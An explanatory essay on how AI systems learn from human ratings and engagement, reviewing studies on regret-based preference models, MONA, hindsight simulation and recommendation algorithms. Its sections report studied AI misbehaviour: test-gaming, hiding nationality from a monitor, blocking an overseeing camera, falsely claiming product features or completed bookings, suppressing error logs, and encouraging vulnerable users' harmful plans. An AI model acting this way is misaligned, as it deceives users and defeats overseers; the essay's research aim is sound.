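Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1, so the value of its position is −5. In clip A it drives two steps towards the destination, and in clip B it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But A ends at a position with value −3 and B at one with value −7. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for A and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for B, so the regret formula predicts that people will choose A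 about 98% of the time.

The partial return can also be higher for the worse clip. Knox and colleagues describe a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clips, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher partial return.

When results depend on luck, the researchers define regret as the negative of the sum of the advantages of the actions in the clip. A winning lottery ticket then still counts as a bad purchase, because the advantage depends on a ticket's average value. People may not always judge that way, and the researchers suspect that the instructions could lead people to rate either the decision or its outcome.

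To find out which model fits people better, the team taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each road surface had its own cost. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. On a measure of prediction error, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual answers very well, but regret improved on guessing by nearly twice as much. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants also tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, which the usual formula can't explain.

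The choice of model affected the final behaviour less when there was plenty of data. With about 180 or more human comparisons, both models led to near-perfect driving, and regret did better mainly with fewer than 100. These results somewhat favour partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, partial return produced worse driving than choosing moves at random.

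The game also suited the regret model because participants knew the cost of everything and could see the whole map, so they could judge how good each position was. Someone comparing two pieces of mortgage advice may also be thinking about the future, but can't see everything that could follow from each one.

Partial return has another weakness, which recalls the circling robots. Suppose each step towards a goal has a reward of -1, and a learner mistakenly adds 2 to every reward, so that each step gives +1. An agent trained on these rewards would do best by never reaching the goal. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted comparisons between clips of equal length, so even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't show whether taking longer is good or bad. Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare clips by regret and the learner knows it, unlimited comparisons are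 enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

### Why the exact advantage is safe to use as a reward

Most learners are designed as if people compared clips by partial return. If people compare them by regret instead, such a learner estimates the advantage but uses it as a reward function. Knox and colleagues show in a later paper that this mistake would be harmless if the estimate were exact.

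No action has an advantage above zero, so an agent that receives the advantage as its reward can never get a total above zero. It gets zero by taking the best action every time, and any other action lowers the total by an amount that later actions can't make up. This holds for every value of γ. In the scrolling example, scrolling would have a reward of −1.6 and sleeping a reward of 0, so an agent would choose sleep however many steps ahead it planned.

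Going round in circles doesn't pay either. Without discounting, and if results are predictable, the advantage of an action is

A = reward + V(next state) − V(current state)

An agent that moves to a better state gains the difference in value, and it loses the same amount when it moves back. Over a complete loop these gains and losses cancel, leaving only the true rewards collected along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended a bonus of this form in 1999 as a way to reward progress without changing the best policy.

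A learned estimate of the advantage is seldom exact, and comparing clips of equal length leaves its overall level undetermined. If the best actions score 0.2 instead of 0, a loop of good moves has a positive total, and the agent may never finish. If they score −0.2, every step lowers the total, and the agent may rush to end the task when it should have carried on. Trainers who press the reward key for every good move cause the first error, because their praise resembles the advantage with a bonus added.

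Such errors often make no difference. Knox and colleagues compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action, in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated comparisons. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the totals around loops correctly predicted which agent would do better. They also included clips that continue after the task has ended, when every reward is known to be 0. This gave the learner a fixed reference point and moved the scores of the best actions part of the way to zero. They warn that a bias towards finishing or not finishing remains common.

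The simpler remedy is to choose the highest-scoring action without adding up scores over time, as TAMER does. Knox and colleagues point out that RLHF for language models does much the same, treating each answer as a complete task, as if γ were 0. That is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, since a conversation has many turns. If the scores are estimates of the advantage, the value of γ doesn't matter and the practice makes sense. This may help explain why RLHF works as well as it does. But if developers added up the same scores over a whole conversation, and good answers scored above zero, a chatbot could raise its total by making the conversation longer.

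### When a learner rewards an agent for being nearly there

A learner can also make the much more dangerous mistake of treating the value function itself as reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, begin with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she makes the same choice but dislikes vegetables and eats them only as a means to health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

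In their model of choice, people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. For two clips that start in the same state and have predictable results, this model predicts the same choices as regret, because the starting value is the same for both. The learner that Knox and colleagues describe uses these choices to score *actions*, so it can recover the advantage, while Marklund and colleagues consider one that scores *states*, as if people liked being in some states more than others. They prove that if this learner assumes partial return and sees unlimited single-step comparisons that link all the states, it learns the value function, plus or minus a constant.

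They show the harm in an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it chooses to move, it has a small chance, ε, of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay indefinitely or move again to reach the goal, which has a large reward, M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. Leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full cycle lasts about 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 a step. No policy does better. Suppose the proxy reward is correct except that it gives 5 for the intermediate state, because people approve of getting there. Under the proxy, the full cycle earns (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03 a step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 a step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and gets a true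 reward of −1 a step, the worst possible result.

| What the agent receives | Per step, full cycle | Per step, staying in the intermediate state | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 | Completes the cycle |
| True reward, but 5 in the intermediate state | 1.03 | 5 | Stays |
| Value, counted from 0 in the common state | 1.92 | 97.06 | Stays |
| Advantage | 0 | −1.97 | Completes the cycle |

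A much smaller error would have been enough to keep the agent in the intermediate state. Under the condition Marklund and colleagues derive, the agent stays whenever the proxy reward there is above about 0.99. The true reward is −1, so an error of 2 is enough in a task where the goal is worth 100. The agent would stay even if the proxy were a mixture of 97% true reward and 3% value.

The advantage avoids this because it depends on what the agent does next. The intermediate state has a high value, 97.06 more than the common state, because the goal is one step away. But an agent that stays there for another step gets a reward of −1 and misses the 0.97 that a good policy earns on average, so the advantage of staying is −1 − 0.97 = −1.97. Moving on to the goal has an advantage of 0. A person is right to give a thumbs-up when the agent reaches the intermediate state, but a learner that treats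 the approval as a reward for being in that state will keep rewarding the agent for staying there.

Marklund and colleagues find a similar pattern in an earlier Atari experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018). In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the experiment shows that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed, although the game gave no points for climbing.

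They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often start by asking a patient to wait a minute or so before washing their hands, then gradually lengthen the wait. A system that learned its reward function from therapists' choices might count each short wait as a success. A cured patient stops coming, so the system would collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

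Both cases have the two features that make the three-state example go wrong. The agent can rarely return to what matters most, and it can easily linger somewhere promising that is worth little in itself. If the goal were easy to revisit, a small bonus on the way would do less harm. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value. The therapist is hypothetical, and a company would probably notice and correct that fault, but Marklund and colleagues worry that the company would then have to find and correct the next one.

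### Approving one step at a time

If human judgements already contain a forecast, a system could leave the planning to the judge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the researchers, at Google DeepMind, designed it for future systems whose plans may be too complicated for people to check. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the action that maximises

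reward now + expected later rewards

while a MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may be a person, a group of people or another AI system. It may take as long as it needs to decide, but must not wait to see what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, provided each step looks worthwhile to the overseer when the agent takes it.

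MONA is meant to prevent what the researchers call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a series of actions its designers would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass, for example by giving every test the same correct answer. It scored high in training, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote much better code.

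Ordinary training led to similar tricks in two other experiments. A model that assessed loan applications learned to pass on the applicant's nationality in disguised form, because nationality helped predict how the loan would turn out and a monitor was checking the model's notes for any mention of it. In a simple grid world, an agent blocked the camera watching it so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both tricks, even though the overseer couldn't detect them.

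This works because a MONA agent gains nothing from preparing a later trick. Writing an easy test earns reward only at the next step, when the code passes, and MONA doesn't count that reward towards the decision about the test. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is, so an AI system that distorts people's forecasts remains a problem. The researchers say that MONA does not cure sycophancy, because flattery can earn approval in a single step.

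The method also rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring each move in advance would probably have marked it down, and a MONA agent would not have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues found that better forecasts from the overseer produced better agents, and that even noisy forecasts could work well. They wanted MONA ready for more capable systems but did not recommend it for those of 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm.

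A MONA agent is short-sighted in the sense that it optimises one step at a time. This is different from learning from a short-sighted judge, who considers only how things feel now. The scrolling example shows how the two combine:

| What the person rates | System takes the highest-rated action | System adds up ratings over time (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| How pleasant the moment is | Scrolling, by 2 to 0 | Sleep, by 4.5 to 2.9 |
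| How the action compares with the best one, counting tomorrow | Sleep, by 0 to −1.6 | Sleep if the ratings are exact, but inflated ratings can make the system stall or circle |

A system that pursues only the next rating does well with people who think ahead when they rate, but badly with people who rate only the moment. A system that adds up ratings over time can make good use of honest reports about each moment, including the tired morning, but it can go wrong when ratings already account for the future. A developer who doesn't know which kind of rating people are giving can't choose how far ahead the system should look, and real ratings are probably a mixture of both.

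MONA also depends entirely on how well the overseer can predict. If the overseer underestimates how tired people are after a late night, the agent has no other way to find out. Letting the overseer see the results before giving approval could correct such mistakes, but when Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return, even though the agent still optimised one step at a time. An overseer who follows the method can read the research on sleep before approving another hour of scrolling, but can't wait until the next morning to see how this particular user feels.

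## What happens when a model is trained on ratings given before the outcome is known?

A user who rates a chatbot's advice on the spot has to predict where it will lead, just as MONA's overseer has to predict where an action will lead. The user is worse off in one respect, because much of what they know may come from the chatbot itself. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot whether a television has 8K resolution, and is told that it does, will expect to get an 8K television and will rate the chatbot accordingly, whether or not the claim is true.

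*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) argues that RLHF on ratings given before the outcome is known rewards an assistant for making users optimistic, even when the optimism leads to bad decisions. The paper's remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated outcome before giving their judgement.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

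Liang and colleagues divide an episode into a conversation and a later period in which the user acts on it. The user's utility is the return over that later period. Nobody knows it when the conversation ends, so an immediate rating has to rely on an estimate. In slightly simplified notation, the two estimates they compare are

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

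Here s is the state of the world after the conversation, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and z is the user's state of mind. EU(s, z) is the expected return when someone in that state of mind acts in that world. The foresight value uses probabilities from the user's own beliefs, b, while the hindsight value uses probabilities from a *world model*, a system that predicts what will happen using its own information, w.

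The assistant's answer changes z, which appears twice in the foresight value. z affects what the user will do, which is the purpose of advice, and how likely the user thinks a good result is. Only the effect on the user's actions remains in the hindsight value, provided the developers don't give the world model the conversation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheap television's listing omits its resolution and that 30% of such sets have 8K. A set with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, a set without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

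| Assistant's answer | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has 8K" | Buys it, 95% sure of getting 8K | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| "The listing doesn't say" | Leaves without buying | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight value favours the false claim, whereas training on hindsight value favours the honest answer. A more convincing false claim would get an even higher foresight score.

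The world model can be wrong too. Liang and colleagues reply that its errors do not depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort them. That is true, but the assistant can still learn to recommend whatever the world model already rates too highly. If the world model put the chance of 8K at 60%, for example, the false claim would have a hindsight value of 0.2 and training would favour it again.

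### Three simulated advice services

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop, restaurant guide and course-advice service. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the features, some of which were marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them.

The training used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, in place of people. It simulated the customers, their purchases and the outcomes, and generated the feedback. It compared conversations with two shops' assistants and chose the more satisfactory service, either straight after the conversations or after it was told whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The researchers call the second condition partial hindsight. They used about 10,000 comparisons for each service to train two smaller models,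 Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

The researchers then scored what each customer actually got, and called this score true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,860 when a suitable television was available for $1,438 scored 0.77.

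As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The figures below are for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction also rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO here means the usual RLHF procedure, while DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
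| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Average satisfaction was almost perfect, but true utility was −0.71, much worse than the 0 that customers would have scored by walking out. The restaurant and course simulations showed the same pattern. The row with the smaller simulator supports the researchers' claim that the world model need not be very accurate, since using that simulator reduced the gain above zero by only a third.

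The training also affected performance outside shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B's average score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback in the shop, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### The same assistants with 200 people

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and assigned each of them one of 10 shopping scenarios and one of two assistants, with 100 people per assistant. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on the simulated customers' feedback. Participants received a requirement, used preset questions to ask about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and then buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.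 The researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by only 0.05, which is well within the random variation for groups of this size. A company that compared the two assistants by asking customers to rate the chat would have found no meaningful difference. The other three differences are far too large to be due to chance. People who gave the assistant trained with hindsight higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher true utility, but the two measures were not significantly correlated for the other assistant.

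This is good evidence that training on immediate feedback can produce an assistant that real people like and then regret using. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because participants took about five minutes, risked none of their own money, and learned the "outcome" from a message about whether an imaginary product had a feature. They also used the assistant only once. A regular customer would learn after a purchase or two that the assistant says yes to everything, and might start to rate it lower.

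In a follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how the training had changed the same kind of models. When the listing did not mention a feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When the listing showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. They attributed the change more to the model no longer reporting the information it had than to confusion about the products.

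The model's paltering also became more harmful after RLHF. *Paltering* means misleading someone with literal truths, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning the risk. The estimated loss of utility from a paltering answer rose from 0.49 to 0.89, although people often disagree about which answers count as paltering. The follow-up uses the same shop and models as the original work and shares several of its researchers, so it is more useful for explaining the original result than for confirming it.

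### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A rater can also lack information about the past. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what an assistant did and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. They prove that, if each course of events always looks the same to the evaluator, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours whatever behaviour has the highest *apparent* return, which is the evaluator's average estimate of the return given what they saw.

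In their example, an assistant installs software, can add a command that suppresses error messages, and is scored by an evaluator who reads the log. Suppose an installation fails. Again with invented numbers, the evaluator would score a visible error at −5, a concealed failure at −6, and leaving the software alone at 0. If the log is blank and the evaluator sees a 20% chance that the assistant concealed a failure, and otherwise assumes it left the software alone, the blank log scores 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. This is higher than the −5 for a visible error, so the assistant learns to suppress errors. If the evaluator put the chance at 90%, the blank log would score −5.4, and the assistant would do better to leave the error visible.

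Suspicious evaluators cause a different problem. In another version, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the evaluator takes that silence to mean the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

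Their main theorem applies when evaluators see a fixed part of events and the policy that looks best to them is not among the truly best ones. Compared with a truly best policy, that policy must do at least one of two things. It may look better while making evaluators overestimate its results more, which the researchers call *deceptive inflation*. Or it may make evaluators underestimate its results less while achieving worse results, which they call *overjustification*.

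In four small tests, a learner told what evaluators can see and what they believe found the best policy three times, while standard RLHF never did. More feedback can't fix the remaining failure, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so ratings based on the log can't teach the learner to prefer one over the other. Practical systems would also have to find out what each evaluator believes.

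Liang and colleagues describe their problem as distinct from the one Lang and colleagues study, because Lang and colleagues do not consider the decisions the user makes after the conversation. The mathematics is similar, though, since a future outcome is one more thing the rater hasn't seen. Liang and colleagues also consider persuasion. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on the assistant's words, which excludes cases such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing.

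### Training on simulated users' thumbs-up

Both lines of work concern well-meaning raters who lack information. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also included users who reward bad advice because they like hearing it, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

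Some users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. They tended to give negative feedback when the assistant reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. A real customer would find out at the airport, long after giving a positive rating. Other users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to take drugs or steal, and approved of answers that supported these urges, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

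Few real users would reward such answers, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic. They responded with an experiment in which only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If that result holds for real users, a small minority is enough to cause the problem, and average ratings would hardly reveal it. The researchers ran no experiments with real people, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct.

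Mixing ordinary safety data into the training examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of them. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking case the assistant stopped lying and learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

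*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that the developers of a production chatbot ruled out training it directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

### Where simulated hindsight falls short

RLHS would remove the reward for lying about the booking, as long as the simulation continued to the airport. It works less well for options the user never took. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it and had no reason to complain. With partial hindsight, people learn only about the item they chose, so an assistant's rating doesn't suffer when it leaves out a better one. Similarly, people in the human study who didn't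 buy anything got no new information, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would have kept its rating.

The researchers also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the rater receives all the information, and it aligned satisfaction with true utility. A shop can supply this information from its table of product features, but no such table exists for careers or marriages.

The goals in these experiments were easy to check, too. Each customer had a fixed requirement, which an option either met or did not. The course-advice simulation could check whether a course offered a certificate, but not whether the student was glad to have spent a year on it. Real customers sometimes discover that 8K resolution makes no difference to them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in their preferences and tolerance of risk, and suggest adding models of individual users to the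 simulation. Building those models would require an accurate account of what each user wants, which the feedback was supposed to provide.

A separate check tested how well a language model can stand in for the customer. Thirty people judged each of 10 scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model every time. The model's purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. Ten scenarios are too few to settle the question, because a model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match all ten about 6% of the time. A majority vote also hides the choices of unusual users, the minority who mattered most in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

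How far ahead the simulation has to look depends on how much the distant future counts. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N steps of what follows, the error in the difference in return between two options is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the limit is 9 when N is 0, the case Liang and colleagues equate with ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 0.38 after 30 steps. With γ at 0.99, reaching 0.38 takes about 550 steps. The theorem assumes the simulated steps are correct, but predictions usually get worse the further ahead they go. Their simulations stopped at a single purchase, and they expect more complicated situations to need simulations that adapt to the user and the setting.

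Researchers have begun to build longer simulations. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of everyday life in which delayed outcomes of earlier actions affect what people do later. In one 60-day run, the simulator produced more meaningful chains of events and fewer near-repetitions than four simpler methods. That makes the simulated lives more coherent, but a coherent simulation can still be wrong about what will happen to someone over the next two months.

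Even a perfect simulation would not help the person in bed at eleven, who already knows what a tired morning is like and might still rate the scrolling app highly.

### Ratings after the fact can be wrong too

If the person waits for the real outcome, their judgement may depend on luck. Suppose travel insurance costs $50, and one in a hundred travellers without it loses $20,000. Skipping the insurance costs $200 on average, so buying it is the better choice for most people. But 99 travellers in 100 end up better off by skipping it. If raters compare the two pieces of advice by their outcomes, the usual formula for turning comparisons into scores rates "skip it" higher than "buy it" by ln 99, or about 4.6.

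Numerical ratings would solve this problem if people marked the advice down in proportion to the loss, but a scale from 1 to 5 can't represent a loss 400 times the premium. An informed judgement in advance would be better than hindsight here. Simulation could help more than experience in such cases, because it could show a rater the results for a thousand travellers at once. A system that learns from outcomes could also try to influence which outcomes people notice. Lang and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the learned policy hides bad luck and gives up some reward to reveal good luck, although it can't control the luck itself.

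There is still little evidence on how real users' judgements change. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that prompted them to rate chatbot conversations immediately and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Among the 71 conversations rated both times, trust fell for 32 and rose for 8. One participant had relied on a chatbot when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

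Of the five measures, only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a fifth of the time. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email on the same subject doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. The researchers cannot tell whether people's judgement had improved, their expectations had changed, or hindsight bias had made them feel they knew all along. One participant became warier of flattering answers because the repeated survey questions drew attention to them.

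A question can change people's ratings even when they haven't learned the outcome. In an experiment reported in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people chose between a chatbot's normal answers and answers from a version retrained to act less like an oracle on personal matters. They preferred the retrained version 46% of the time by default, and 53% of the time when asked to consider self-discovery. A follow-up survey that asks people to think again may therefore change their ratings just by asking.

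People also adapt to what has happened to them, and an AI system can influence how they adapt. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction, and finds that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is satisfied. Her hindsight rating would be high, sincere and based on experience, even though the outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

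RLHS does not protect against a system that changes what users like, because Liang and colleagues' formulas treat preferences as fixed. They let the assistant change only what the user believes and does. Carroll and colleagues let preferences change too. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but then comes to believe them and rates each later one at 100. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings he gives at each step will show him the theories whenever it has more than two steps.

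Relying on Bob's original preferences would prevent that, but if he already believed in the conspiracies when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep showing them to him even after he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either encouraged influence that people would not want or was too cautious to be practical.

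## What do clicks and viewing time reveal about what people want?

Companies have to ask users for ratings, but they can record clicks and viewing times whenever someone uses their platforms. They call this kind of behaviour *engagement*, and many rank content by how much engagement they expect it to get. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of behaviour, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

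Viewing time has an advantage over a rating of mortgage advice, because someone who has watched videos for an hour knows what the hour was like. But people can keep watching past the point where they would rather have stopped.

### A bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach.

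Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. When an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. Three quantities describe a feed:

- *Moreishness*, p, is the chance that an item appeals to system 1.
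- *Span*, q, is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still has something to gain from another.
- The *relative value* of an item is v/W, where v is its average benefit to system 2 while system 2 is still interested, and W is the benefit of spending the time on something else.

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, system 1 may keep the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. So, for anyone who opens the app,

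average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average reflective utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W = 1 and v = 1.4 (invented numbers), and a platform tries two changes to its feed. One adds cliffhangers, which raise p. The other adds more varied videos, which stay worthwhile for longer and so raise q.

| Feed | p | q | Items system 2 wants | Extra items | Session length | Reflective utility |
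|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 1.75 |
| With cliffhangers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| With more variety | 0.2 | 0.84 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 2.25 |

Both changes lengthen the average session by 24%, but the cliffhangers remove most of the benefit to the user, while the variety increases it. A platform that compared only average session lengths would see no difference between the two changes.

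If the platform kept adding cliffhangers, sessions would get longer until p reached two thirds, when the average session would be seven items long and its reflective utility would be zero. If p rose further, the utility would be negative, and the user, thinking ahead with system 2, would stop opening the app. Engagement would then drop from seven items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

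Moreish content can also be good. If v rose with p, so that v = 1.4 + p, reflective utility would increase until p reached about 0.55, then fall to zero at about 0.86, where sessions are longest. A platform could therefore be right for months to treat longer sessions as a good sign and then be wrong, and session lengths alone would not show when this changed.

### What session length leaves out

The platform could tell the two changes apart by asking people how long they had wanted to stay. Users of both feeds watched 6.5 items, but users of the feed with cliffhangers had wanted five, while users of the more varied feed had wanted 6.25. The number of people who open the app is also informative, because system 2 makes that decision. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted viewing, because it would also be zero if nobody opened the app.

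A platform could also survey people's satisfaction after each session and compare it with session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that among long enough sessions, utility rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q. Falling satisfaction would therefore reveal an extremely moreish feed, but q is greater than p in both of the altered feeds above, so satisfaction would rise with length in both. The platform would also have to compare average satisfaction between the feeds.

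All of this treats what system 2 wants as the person's actual preferences, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) leaves this more open. In its model, each person chooses items based on their own mix of temptation and "enrichment", which can stand for stated preferences, long-term benefits or whatever else they really want to optimise. The model therefore applies more widely, but a platform would still have to decide what to measure as enrichment.

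Clicks can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose the option they value most from the two items a platform recommends. Popular items please everyone moderately, while niche items bore most people and delight a few, but a click on either counts the same. If few enough people love the niche items, a platform that maximises clicks will never show them, so it will never find out who those people are.

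Besbes and colleagues compared this with a mixed policy, which starts by showing one item of each type and then adapts to what the user picks. For a platform with a discount factor of 0.99, the mixed policy lost 0.12% of engagement and raised users' utility by 53.4%. A platform that cared only about the present would lose 10.6% of its engagement and raise users' utility by 29.3%. The sizes of these effects depend on the invented audience, but their cause is general, since a click shows which option someone preferred but little about how much they liked it.

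### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for people's actual preferences and another for their ideal preferences, and compared them. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, then used the answers to train models to predict both.

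In the main, preregistered experiment, 6,488 new participants rated how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. Each participant then received one recommendation from ten further articles, which was based on their predicted actual preferences, based on their predicted ideal preferences, or picked at random. The ideal version was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual version was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. Both did better than the random recommendation on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two versions would have picked different articles. The figures are averages on seven-point scales, except in the first and last rows.

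| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
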